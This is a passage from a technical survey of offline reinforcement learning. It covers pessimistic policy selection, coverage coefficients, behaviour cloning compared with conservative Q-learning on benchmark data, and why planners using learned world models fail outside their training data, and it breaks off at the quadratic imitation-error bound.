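Each interval is the estimate plus or minus $\sqrt{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)/(2n_a)}$, cut off at 1, where $n_a$ is the number of patients who took drug $a$, $|\mathcal A| = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With probability at least 95%, all three intervals contain the true rates.

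Drug 2 has the highest estimate, and choosing it lowers the recovery rate by 0.40 compared with drug 1. Drug 3 has the highest lower bound, and choosing it costs only 0.14. So pessimism misses the best drug here, but its loss has a limit that does not depend on drug 2 at all. Let $R(a)$ be the true rate of drug $a$, $R^-(a)$ its lower bound, $a^*$ the best drug and $\hat a$ the chosen one. Jiang and Xie give an argument that amounts to two steps:

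$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

The left inequality holds because $R^-(\hat a)$ is a valid lower bound, and the right one holds because no drug has a higher lower bound than $\hat a$. So the loss is at most the gap between the best drug's true rate and its lower bound, here $0.80 - 0.55 = 0.25$. If the clinic had tried a hundred more drugs on a few patients each, this limit would grow only through the logarithm in the interval. But each extra drug would give a clinic that picks the highest estimate another chance to be misled by a lucky streak.

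The same argument works with any other drug in place of $a^*$. If the clinic had never tried drug 1, pessimism would still guarantee a result within 0.07 of drug 3's.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, 2021) proved that for any dataset size $n$ of at least 500, there is a bandit problem in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data, yet choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses nearly 0.3 on average compared with always choosing the best action. In the same problems, the loss from choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

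### Scoring a policy by its worst consistent value function

In problems with many steps, the learner needs a lower bound on the return of each policy. It could subtract the error bound from the estimated return, but that error bound contains the policy's concentrability coefficient. The coefficient depends on how often the policy would visit each state-action pair in the real environment, which the learner does not know. A popular alternative subtracts a penalty from the value of every pair, with larger penalties for rarer pairs. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warned that such penalties can be so pessimistic that the learner misses good policies. They proposed applying pessimism to whole value functions instead:

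1. For each candidate policy $\pi$, keep every function in the class $\mathcal F$ whose estimated Bellman error on the recordings is below a small threshold. Call this set $\mathcal F_\pi$. The threshold allows for sampling error, so the true value function $Q^\pi$ stays in the set with high probability.
2. Score the policy by the lowest return that any remaining function gives it, $J^-(\pi) = \min_{f \in \mathcal F_\pi} J_f(\pi)$. Since $Q^\pi$ is one of these functions, the score is at most the true return.
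3. Choose the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest score.

On the two-state route, a perfect expert's recordings contain only the pair (on-route, follow). For the policy that always follows, every remaining function must give this pair a value close to $H$, because the pair earns a reward of 1 and leads back to itself. For a policy that strays at once, the recordings do not restrict the value of straying, so some remaining function sets it to zero and the policy scores zero. The learner therefore chooses to follow. Straying would also score zero if it led to a better road, so pessimism can make the learner miss an improvement that is missing from the recordings.

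Every remaining function has a small Bellman error on the recordings, so the density-ratio argument from the previous section limits how far a policy's score can fall below its true return. Let $\Pi$ be the set of candidate policies and $C(\pi)$ the coefficient of policy $\pi$. For any comparison policy $\pi'$ in $\Pi$, Jiang and Xie derive

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; H^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

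The corresponding bound for picking the policy with the highest estimate has $\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C(\pi)$ in place of $C(\pi')$. The requirement that $C(\pi')$ be finite and moderate is called single-policy coverage. The learner doesn't need to know which policy the data cover, and the bound holds for all comparison policies at once. If the best policy has an infinite coefficient but a decent one has a coefficient of 3, the learner is still guaranteed to do almost as well as the decent policy, given enough data.

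Completeness is now necessary only for the comparison policy. For every other candidate, $\mathcal F$ has to contain the value function $Q^\pi$, so that step 1 keeps it. This requirement is why the result doesn't contradict the 2026 counterexample of Liu, Snyder and Wei, in which the learner fails although the data cover the best policy. Their learner has a class of candidates for the best policy's value function, but the class need not contain the value functions of all other policies.

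Scoring every policy separately is impractical when there are many. Jiang and Xie describe a faster version that starts from a policy choosing actions at random. It finds the worst consistent value function for the current policy, shifts probability towards the actions to which this function assigns high values, and repeats. The finished system picks one of the policies from these rounds at random at the start of each episode. *OPRIDE* (2026) bases learning from preferences on Bellman-consistent pessimism, using data that contain people's judgements about which of two recordings is better.

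### From expert data to mixed data

Rashidinejad and colleagues studied how the difficulty of learning differs between expert recordings and recordings of mixed quality. They considered environments with a finite number $S$ of states and measured the data's coverage by the best policy's coefficient, written $C$ here. If the best policy made the recordings, $C = 1$. A larger $C$ means that the recordings also contain other behaviour, or contain the best policy's state-action pairs in the wrong proportions.

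Their cleanest result is for one-step decisions with two or more possible states. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound in each state gives an average loss of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C-1)}{n}} + \frac{S}{n},$$

and they proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms. The term $S/n$ comes from states in which the recordings never contain the best action. The square root comes from having to tell good actions from bad ones in mixed data. With 100 states and 10,000 samples, the expression equals 0.01 for $C = 1$ and 0.11 for $C = 2$. Halving the loss takes about twice as much data near $C = 1$ and four times as much when $C$ is clearly larger.

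Copying the most frequent action in each state does not give this smooth transition. When $C$ is between 1 and 2, the data can contain the wrong action more often than the right one in some states. Rashidinejad and colleagues constructed a problem in which copying the majority loses at least $C - 1$ per decision, or 0.2 for $C = 1.2$, however much data there is, while the loss of the pessimistic learner goes to zero. With only one state, however, copying the majority is the better method for $C < 2$, because its error falls exponentially with $n$.

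For sequential problems, they estimated rewards and transition probabilities from counts and subtracted a penalty from each value update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r(s,a) - b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The penalty $b(s,a)$ is proportional to $H/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data. A rarely recorded pair therefore gets a low value, and so do the pairs that lead to it. For any $C$, the loss is at most of order $\sqrt{SCH^5/n}$. When $C$ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly $1/n$, the loss is at most of order $SH^4/n$. The lower bound that holds for every algorithm is

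$$\frac{SH^2}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{S(C-1)H^3}{n}}.$$

Apart from powers of $H$, the upper and lower bounds agree when the data are either very close to an expert's or clearly mixed. Between these cases, when $C$ is from about $1 + 1/n$ to 1.1, the upper bound contains $C$ where the lower bound contains $C - 1$. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured that the pessimistic algorithm is optimal in this range too, but confirmed it only for a small three-step example.

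These lower bounds prove that for each value of $C$, every algorithm has a large loss on at least one problem. They do not prove that single-policy coverage is necessary for learning, because particular problems with a large or infinite $C$ can still be easy. If the best driver takes some unrecorded action once in a million steps, $C$ is infinite, but failing to learn that action adds little to the loss. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their assumption can be relaxed in this way, by allowing the best policy to spend a small share of its time on uncovered pairs. Large ratios are also harmless when the learner can correctly generalise from recorded states to unrecorded ones, as linear functions sometimes allow.

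Single-policy coverage is also not sufficient without assumptions about the function class. Che's table of known results lists it as sufficient when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, but not when the class only contains the value function of a single policy.

### Matching the expert and knowing the environment

Expert data are the extreme case of single-policy coverage. The coverage coefficient is 1 for the expert and infinite for any policy that takes an action the expert never took. The data can therefore be ideal for imitating the expert but useless for predicting what happens outside the behaviour the expert demonstrated.

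Learning a good policy therefore requires different data from learning an accurate model of the environment. To learn a good policy, the learner needs data covering what one good policy does. To predict the consequences of arbitrary actions, it needs data on those actions in the relevant states, or a justified way of generalising to them. Pessimism steers the learner away from policies whose consequences are uncertain, but it does not provide the missing information, so the learner's predictions about those policies can remain completely wrong.

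The expert's coefficient of 1 also holds only under the conditions of the recording. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, point out that it rises if the starting states change between recording and use, even if the expert's policy stays the same. If a driver on the two-state route started off-route, the expert's coefficient would be infinite.

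Kumar and colleagues also proved that pessimism and rewards give no general advantage over behaviour cloning when $C = 1$. They assumed that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, as in a task that the system either completes or fails. Under this assumption, every learner has an average loss of at least order $SH/n$ on some problem, and cloning achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. All of this loss comes from states missing from the recordings, where no method has information about which action to take.

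Offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning when the task or the data are more favourable. Many tasks have only a few *critical states*, in which most actions lead to failure. For example, a robot hand can approach a cup along many paths but has to close its fingers correctly. Offline reinforcement learning can use rewards to learn that many approaches are equally good, whereas cloning uses data to reproduce the expert's particular approach. Kumar and colleagues proved that offline reinforcement learning has an advantage over cloning on tasks with few critical states, in a simplified setting where every state-action pair appears often enough in the data.

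The data can also come from a noisy expert, in which case they include mistakes and their consequences. If such data cover the state-action pairs that the best policy visits often, Kumar and colleagues' bound on the loss of pessimistic learning grows as $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$. For cloning, imperfect data add the term $(C-1)H/2$ to the bound, which quickly makes the guarantee useless. For $H = 40$, this term reaches 1, the largest possible loss, at $C = 1.05$.

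### Experiments with expert and mixed data

Researchers commonly test these ideas on *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for simulated tasks. Its walking and running tasks include data from policies of different quality. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" contains all the data collected while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" is half medium and half expert data.

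*Hopper* is a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. Dataset sizes and returns listed in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) show how different the recordings are:

| Hopper dataset | Steps | Episodes | Average episode length | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 999,494 | 1,027 | 973 | 3,511 |
| Medium | 999,906 | 2,186 | 457 | 1,422 |
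| Medium-replay | 402,000 | 2,041 | 197 | 467 |

The expert nearly always stays upright until the time limit, so its million steps contain few falls. The replay data have the lowest return and the most falls per step. They contain about five episodes per 1,000 steps, compared with about two in the medium data and one in the expert data.

The medium-expert mixture satisfies single-policy coverage even though half of its data is poor. The other half comes from the expert, so no state-action pair can be more than twice as frequent under the expert as in the data, and the expert's coverage coefficient is at most 2. The bound for pessimistic learning is therefore at most $\sqrt 2$ times what it would be with the same amount of data all from the expert, whereas a cloned policy imitates the poor half as well.

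Narrow data can be worse for reinforcement learning than for cloning. Fu and colleagues report that standard algorithms trained on expert trajectories alone can produce value estimates that diverge. If the learner overestimates the value of an action that never appears in the data, nothing corrects the error, which then enters the targets for other states. Fu and colleagues also included mazes in D4RL where no recording shows the whole required route, so the learner has to combine parts of several recordings. D4RL is still in regular use. For example, *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses its random, expert and mixed datasets and describes the random data as the hardest to learn from because they contain no expert guidance.

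Kumar and colleagues compared cloning directly with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic method that lowers the estimated values of actions absent from the data. They trained a simulated robot arm from camera images on three multi-stage tasks, using the same amount of data each time. The noisy data came from scripted experts with added noise and included failed attempts. Success rates were as follows:

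| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close-open-grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Without careful tuning, CQL was no better than cloning on expert data in two of the three tasks. Tuning, which used only the recordings, improved it considerably, but changing the data had a larger effect. In the hardest task, the success rate rose from 23.5% with expert data to 85.7% with noisy data. These experiments did not test cloning on the noisy data, so it is unclear how much of the gain any learner would have had. On seven Atari games, a method that took only one policy-improvement step from the recorded policy did clearly worse than CQL on the same noisy data.

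Tuned CQL did not have a clear advantage over cloning on every task. On three simulated-hand tasks learned from human demonstrations, the two methods differed by no more than about seven percentage points, within measurement uncertainty. In a medium-sized maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 55.9% of attempts with tuned CQL and 53.2% with cloning. When the expert recordings began from more varied places, the success rates were 67.0% and 55.2%, in line with the prediction that a change in starting states favours reinforcement learning. In a larger maze, both methods nearly always failed.

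### Experiments with exploratory data

D4RL's walking and running data come from policies trained on the same task that the learner is later tested on. By contrast, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, built a set of datasets called ExORL without using any task reward during collection. They collected a million steps in each simulated environment. One of their nine collection methods acted at random. The others looked for states where a learned predictor made large errors, tried to spread visits across the state space, or practised a varied set of skills. The researchers then calculated a chosen task's reward for every recorded step and trained five algorithms on the result, ten times each.

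TD3, a standard method for learning by trial and error that has no protection against unrecorded actions, usually performed best, ahead of CQL and two other methods designed for offline data. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse data reduce the need to extrapolate and give more opportunities to combine parts of different episodes. This fits the theory, in which pessimism compensates for missing coverage and can reduce performance when coverage is already good.

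They also compared exploratory data with the full training record of a two-legged robot that had learned to stand. Using TD3, they trained policies from each dataset to stand, walk, run and flip. Average performance across the four tasks was 106% higher with the exploratory data. The standing data gave good results for standing but transferred poorly to the other tasks. A learner with a new goal needs to know the consequences of actions that were irrelevant to the old one. Researchers still use ExORL to test systems meant to learn many tasks from one dataset. For example, *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses it with four tasks in each of four environments.

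More exploration did not always produce more useful data. In a reaching task with a simulated robot arm, random actions gave better data than any of the eight exploration methods, which drove the arm outside its workspace, where there was little reward. In a running task with a simulated cheetah, none of the datasets led to a policy close to the best one, probably because exploration rarely reached states in which the cheetah runs fast.

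## Why learned dynamics models fail outside their data

A planner with an accurate dynamics model can compare courses of action that nobody has tried, which a learner with a new goal needs to do. But training makes the model accurate only on the kinds of steps in the recordings, and a planner searching for the best predicted result soon evaluates other kinds.

### From a fitted model to a policy

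Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the simplest procedure, which they call *Batch*:

1. Sample state-action pairs from an exploration distribution $\mu$ and record the next state for each. The samples may come from watching an expert, from running an existing controller, or from a simulator that can start in any state.
2. From a class of models, choose the one that best predicts the recorded transitions.
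3. Compute a good policy for the chosen model, using a known cost for each state and action.
4. Run this policy in the real system.

"Agnostic" in their title means that they do not assume realizability, so the class need not contain the true dynamics.

Low costs are good, so let $L(\pi)$ be the expected total discounted cost of policy $\pi$ in the real system. The model $\hat P$ has an average prediction error on the data of

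$$\varepsilon = \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\left[\sum_{s'}\left|\hat P(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a)\right|\right].$$

This sum, called the $L_1$ distance, is 0 when the model gives every next state its true probability and 2 when it gives zero probability to every next state that can occur. If both the model and the system are deterministic, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ means one wrong prediction in 2,000 recorded steps.

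Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the planner produces, and $\pi'$ any policy to compare it with. Ross and Bagnell's Theorem 3.1 is

$$L(\hat\pi) \le L(\pi') + \varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{C(\hat\pi) + C(\pi')}{2}\,K\,\varepsilon, \qquad K = \frac{\gamma\, c_{\text{range}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The planning error $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the amount by which $\pi'$ beats $\hat\pi$ inside the model. It is at most zero if the planner has found the model's best policy. The factor $K$ converts prediction errors into errors in total cost, and it grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The term $c_{\text{range}}$ is the difference between the highest and lowest cost of a single step. $C(\hat\pi)$ and $C(\pi')$ are the concentrability coefficients of the two policies on the data.

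For a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost range of 1, $K$ is 90 and no policy can cost more than 10 in total. Suppose the prediction error is 0.001, the planner is perfect, and the coefficients are 1 for the comparison policy and 10.5 for the planner's. Then the planner's policy costs at most $\tfrac{1 + 10.5}{2} \times 90 \times 0.001 \approx 0.52$ more than the comparison policy.

The policy that strays whenever it can had a coefficient of 10.5 on the careless expert's recordings of the two-state route. If each off-route step costs 1, this policy costs about 4.3 more than the expert, so a perfect planner with such an accurate model cannot choose it. The recordings contain enough straying for the model to predict the cost. With a coefficient of 1,050, the bound would be about 47, which exceeds the largest possible total cost and so rules out no policy. With an infinite coefficient, there is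 no guarantee even if the model predicts every recorded step correctly.

More data can reduce the prediction error only to that of the best model in the class, and the coefficients and $K$ multiply whatever error remains. Ross and Bagnell also constructed cases in which the bound holds with equality, so a better proof could not tighten it in general.

### The simulation lemma

The bound rests on a comparison between the cost $\hat L(\pi)$ that the model predicts for a policy and the policy's real cost. The earlier identity for value functions supplies it: the error in an estimated return equals the horizon times the average Bellman error over the pairs that the policy visits. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the model's predicted total cost from state $s$ onwards. Using the model's value function in that identity gives

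$$\hat L(\pi) - L(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left[\sum_{s'}\left(\hat P(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a)\right)\hat V(s')\right].$$

The values of $\hat V$ differ by at most $c_{\text{range}}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a probability $p$ from one next state to another changes the average of $\hat V$ by at most $p$ times this range, and adds $2p$ to the $L_1$ distance. The inner sum is therefore at most half the range times the distance, and

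$$|\hat L(\pi) - L(\pi)| \le \frac K2\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left[\|\hat P - P\|_1\right] \le \frac K2\,C(\pi)\,\varepsilon.$$

Researchers call this the *simulation lemma*. The first inequality involves only the model's errors on the pairs that the policy visits. The second replaces these with errors on the data, which introduces the coefficient.

The proof of Theorem 3.1 applies the lemma to $\hat\pi$ and $\pi'$. The real cost of $\hat\pi$ exceeds its predicted cost by at most $\tfrac K2 C(\hat\pi)\varepsilon$, and the predicted cost of $\pi'$ exceeds its real cost by at most $\tfrac K2 C(\pi')\varepsilon$. The predicted cost of $\hat\pi$ exceeds that of $\pi'$ by $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$. Adding these three differences gives the theorem.

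A learner cannot measure $\varepsilon$ directly, because each recorded step contains only one next state, not the probability of every possible next state. Ross and Bagnell therefore also state the result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which a learner minimises by choosing the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. If this divergence is $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$, then $\varepsilon \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}}$. To guarantee an $L_1$ error of at most 0.001 from this bound, the divergence must be at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

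### Planning selects for errors

The coefficient of the comparison policy is unavoidable, since no method can be expected to match a policy whose behaviour hardly appears in the data. The coefficient of the planner's own policy is a bigger problem, because it brings back the need for all-policy coverage. Ross and Bagnell conclude that the best exploration distribution for Batch is often uniform over all states and actions, but with a uniform distribution the coefficients grow with the size of the environment.

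They also expect the worst case to occur in practice, because the planner searches for actions with low predicted cost, and the model may predict costs that are far too low where data are scarce.

In the two-state route example, suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each step that follows the route, 0 for the step on which the driver strays, and 1 for every step after that, because there is no way back. A perfect expert never strays, so its recordings do not rule out a model in which straying leaves the driver on the route. Over ten steps, this model predicts a total penalty of 1 for following the route and 0 for straying at every step. A planner that uses the model therefore strays on the first step and incurs a real penalty of 9 over the remaining nine.

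This can happen even if the model is not biased towards low costs. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its cost predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will on average be about 3.2 below that plan's true cost. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) warns that, with models that predict video, considering more candidates can improve planning but also makes excessive optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data.

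In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small controller entirely inside a learned model of the video game Doom, where the player has to avoid fireballs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the controller scored highly in the model by extinguishing incoming fireballs, which is impossible in the real game.

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, met the same problem with a real robot arm. They tried to improve a policy by reinforcement learning inside a video model trained on human demonstrations. The model often predicted success for grasps that would have failed, and the policy learned to exploit these errors. Training became unstable, and the policy's success rate on the real robot fell. When they used the same procedure inside a model trained on the robot's own varied play, real-world success rates rose by up to 65%.

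### Collecting data from the planner's own policy

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to run each new policy and add the results to the data. It adapts DAgger, a method for imitation learning that Ross had developed with others. In every round, the learner

1. plans in the current model to get a policy $\pi_n$;
2. collects new transitions, half from the exploration distribution $\mu$ and half from running $\pi_n$ in the real system;
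3. fits the next model to all transitions collected so far.

The first policy strays from the route, so the new data include actions that lead off it. The next model, trained with these data, predicts where those actions lead, so the next policy stays on the route. An environment where a policy can go wrong in many different ways may need many rounds of data collection and training.

The guarantee no longer contains the coefficient of the planner's policy. By the simulation lemma, the loss in round $n$ depends on the model's average errors on the pairs that $\pi_n$ visits and on those that $\pi'$ visits. The errors on the pairs of $\pi'$ are at most $C(\pi')$ times those on $\mu$. Half the new data come from $\pi_n$ itself and half from $\mu$, so the error on the new data is the average of the error under $\pi_n$ and the error under $\mu$. Since $C(\pi')$ is at least 1, the best policy over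 all rounds satisfies

$$\min_n L(\pi_n) \le L(\pi') + \bar\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + C(\pi')\,K\,\bar\varepsilon,$$

where the bars denote averages over the rounds. With the numbers used above, the added cost is at most 0.09 instead of 0.52. The comparison assumes the same prediction error in both cases, although a model may find the mixed data harder to fit.

In each round, $\bar\varepsilon$ counts a model's errors on data collected *after* the learner chose that model. These errors could stay large if every new policy visited new states. Ross and Bagnell therefore require a *no-regret* learning method, whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If some model in the class predicts all the collected data well and the planner is good, the procedure finds a good policy. Batch can fail even when the class contains such a model and the one it learns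 fits the training data.

Ross and Bagnell tested both procedures on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The exploration data came from three sources: the desired flight path with small random changes to states and actions, an expert controller, and the same controller with noise added to its commands. For hovering, the learner fitted a linear model to 100 new transitions per round, for 50 rounds. A harder version ran for 100 rounds and delayed the controls by one step, which the model class could not represent. They averaged all results over 20 repetitions.

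The iterative method learned to hover well with all three exploration sources, while Batch did so with only one in each version. The iterative method also eventually beat the expert controller. The expert used a linear approximation that was accurate near the hovering position. Noise and delay often pushed the helicopter away from there, into states that the learned model fitted better. In a manoeuvre of four circles with the nose pointing at the centre, the iterative method again succeeded with every source and Batch did not. An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used the expert's data only in the first round. It improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the shrinking share of expert data.

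The same loop is used for much larger models. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains a model on the trajectories its planner produces, and *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds the planner's failed attempts to the training data. Both methods lose the main benefit of offline learning, because they require running a faulty model's plans in the real system or an accurate simulator. A clinic could not test such plans on its patients. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* describes a weaker alternative that gives more weight to recorded steps with actions like the planner's. This needs no new data, but it can't help if the recordings contain no such steps.

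### Errors that grow during a rollout

A model's prediction errors also lead to unfamiliar inputs, regardless of the policy. In training, each prediction starts from a recorded state. To predict 20 steps ahead, the model uses its first prediction as the input for the second, and so on, in a chain called a *rollout*. After the first step, its inputs are slightly wrong even if the actions are exactly those of the expert.

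The simulation lemma partly accounts for this, since $K$ grows with the square of the horizon. But the $L_1$ distance does not measure how far a wrong prediction is from the true state. If a deterministic model places a car one centimetre from its true next position, the distance is 2, the maximum. Models of robots and video always make small errors like this, and what matters is how those errors develop over time.

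Suppose each prediction adds an error of 1 centimetre and multiplies the existing error by $a$. After $k$ steps, the error in centimetres is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{k-1} = \frac{a^k - 1}{a - 1}.$$

For $a = 0.8$, as when a car's steering keeps pulling it back to the lane centre, the error never exceeds 5 centimetres. For $a = 1$ it reaches 20 centimetres after 20 steps, and for $a = 1.2$ it reaches 1.87 metres. The error added at each step can also grow as the predicted states move further from the recorded ones. Replanning after every action limits how much error accumulates, because each rollout then starts from a real observation, but the choice of action still depends on a prediction many steps long.

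Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied such errors in a video model, using 427 hours of data from 210 simulated control tasks and games. In Pong, for example, the ball sometimes jumped back into play after a point. They found that these errors are most common in states that are rare in the data. Their maps of four tasks show that a related error, in how the model encodes and redraws its predicted images, is concentrated near the edge of the visited states. Errors can thus grow during a rollout, because a small error takes it to a less familiar state, where the next error is likely to be larger.

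### Pessimism about the model

Around 2020, researchers began to apply pessimism to learned dynamics so that a planner could avoid unreliable predictions without new data. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) counts two 2020 methods, MOPO and MOReL, among those designed for poorly covered regions. Both train several models on the same recordings. MOPO reduces the predicted reward by a penalty that grows with the models' estimated uncertainty. MOReL treats a state-action pair as unknown when the models disagree about it by more than a threshold, and any plan that reaches such a pair ends there with a very low reward.

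In 2021, Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun gave a theoretical version that resembles pessimism over value functions. The learner keeps every model that fits the recordings about as well as the best one, and scores each policy by its highest predicted cost under any of these models. It then picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest score. Suppose the true dynamics are among the remaining models, and none of these has a prediction error above $\varepsilon$ on the data. The argument for value functions then carries over, with the simulation lemma limiting how far the score of $\pi'$ can exceed its real cost:

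$$L(\hat\pi) \le L(\pi') + \frac K2\,C(\pi')\,\varepsilon.$$

Single-policy coverage is therefore enough. With $K = 90$, $C(\pi') = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the added cost is at most 0.045. This guarantee requires a model class that contains the true dynamics but, unlike the guarantees for value functions, does not require Bellman completeness. But it does require a search over all models consistent with the data, which is impractical for large neural networks. MOPO and MOReL instead use disagreement between models or estimated uncertainty, but both can miss errors because several networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

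Uncertainty estimates can still be informative. Hansen and Wang computed three, one of which measures how much a prediction varies when the model repeats it with different random noise. All three had a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual rollout error on 9,000 held-out sequences. Those sequences came from tasks the model had trained on, however, so the correlation does not show how well the estimates work in an unfamiliar environment.

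### World models trained on expert and broader data

Several teams have recently trained the same kind of model on narrow and on broader data. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) used a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. One version learned from 164 demonstrations. The other learned from an equal mixture of these demonstrations and simulated branches, which start from recorded states and continue for eight steps with noise added to the demonstrated actions. Pandya trained each version 15 times, with the same number of updates for both.

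| | Demonstrations only | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, held-out demonstrations | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Error in block position, random actions | 14.8 pixels | 7.1 pixels |
| Correlation between predicted and true ranking of plans | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Overlap of block and target, acting without planning | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| Overlap of block and target, planning in the model | 43.8% | 78.4% |

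A test on held-out demonstrations would not have distinguished the models. Yet planning with the first made the robot perform much worse than following its cloned policy, while planning with the second made it perform better. Even the second model greatly overestimated progress, predicting an average of 10.9 pixels for its chosen plans, which achieved 1.2. When Pandya replaced its cost predictions with true costs from the simulator, the overlap rose by a further 12.2 percentage points. A separately trained policy that only cloned the demonstrations reached 78.3% overlap, so the broader data had made planning about as good as imitation by this measure.

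Large video models also predict less accurately outside their training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, trained six of them on expert demonstrations and compared the generated arm movements with a simulator's response to the same actions. All six did worse on actions outside the demonstrations. Each model's overall error fell by between 19% and 48% when the training data also included disturbed expert actions, expert actions replayed from other starting states, actions of learned policies and random feasible actions. The test used these same kinds of action, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds missing from both datasets.

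The errors may arise because a model can predict expert recordings without learning what actions do. If the expert always moves towards the block when far from it, the model can predict this movement from the state, and knowing the action adds little. Nam and colleagues changed the action while keeping the state fixed, and found in four environments that the predictions responded less to the action where expert behaviour was narrow. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar insensitivity in five pretrained robot video models when many of the test clips showed failed grasps. The best model's error in object motion was only 10.4% below that of a forecast in which nothing moves, and two models did worse than this forecast.

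Broader data can improve some predictions and worsen others. Zhao and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and replaced half of the successful grasps with failures in which the gripper closed without securing the object. The error on such failures fell from 12.8 to 10.5 pixels, but the error on successfully held objects rose from 7.1 to 7.3. Training on their full mixture of successes and failures cut object error by about a quarter in two pretrained models but raised it from 9.6 to 11.8 pixels in another.

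The extra data also have to resemble what the model will later predict. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained two models on the same 200 expert demonstrations, plus 1,000 episodes each from a learned policy. The model whose extra episodes came from an earlier, more varied version of the policy predicted better at every horizon on both tasks. But in the *PlayWorld* experiments, a model trained on people handling objects freely was the worst at predicting the success rates of 18 robot policies. Yin and colleagues suggest that the variety in these data did not match how the policies behave. The model trained on autonomous robot play was the best, with a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates.

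Hansen and Wang compared sources of data for ten tasks that were new to their model, with 50 episodes per task from each source. They retrained the model on the data and scored a planner that used it on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner scored 0.23 with data from random actions, 0.33 with exploration guided by one of their uncertainty signals, and 0.36 with either expert data or human play. Combining all sources raised the score to 0.39, but with several times as much data. Random actions rarely reach the states that matter for a task, so they can cover less of what the planner needs than an expert does. The small differences between scores are uncertain because each task had only three test episodes.

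Hansen and Wang call hallucination in world models primarily a problem of data coverage, but results from Nam and colleagues complicate this view. They trained models on expert data and tested them on new goals whose states and actions were each familiar but rarely appeared together in training. To rule out vision errors, they gave some models the true positions of all objects. These models still planned well in tasks that only required moving through free space, but planned worse in tasks that required precise contact with an object, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand.

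Missing combinations were thus harmful in some tasks and nearly harmless in others. Nam and colleagues attribute this difference to what each prediction depends on. In free space, the robot's next position depends only on its current position and the action, so a model can learn the rule from any recordings in which those two vary enough and apply it to new combinations. During contact, the effect of an action depends on the combination of robot and block positions, and recordings of free motion contain no information about that effect.

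## How small imitation errors compound with discrete actions

Behaviour cloning needs no dynamics model, so no planner can exploit a model's errors. The remaining risk comes from the cloned policy's own mistakes and the states they lead to. This is easiest to analyse with discrete actions, such as turning left or going straight, because the policy either picks the expert's action or does not.

### The quadratic bound

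Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the expert $\pi_E$ is deterministic, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the copy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert on an average fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expert's steps. Then

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon H^2.$$

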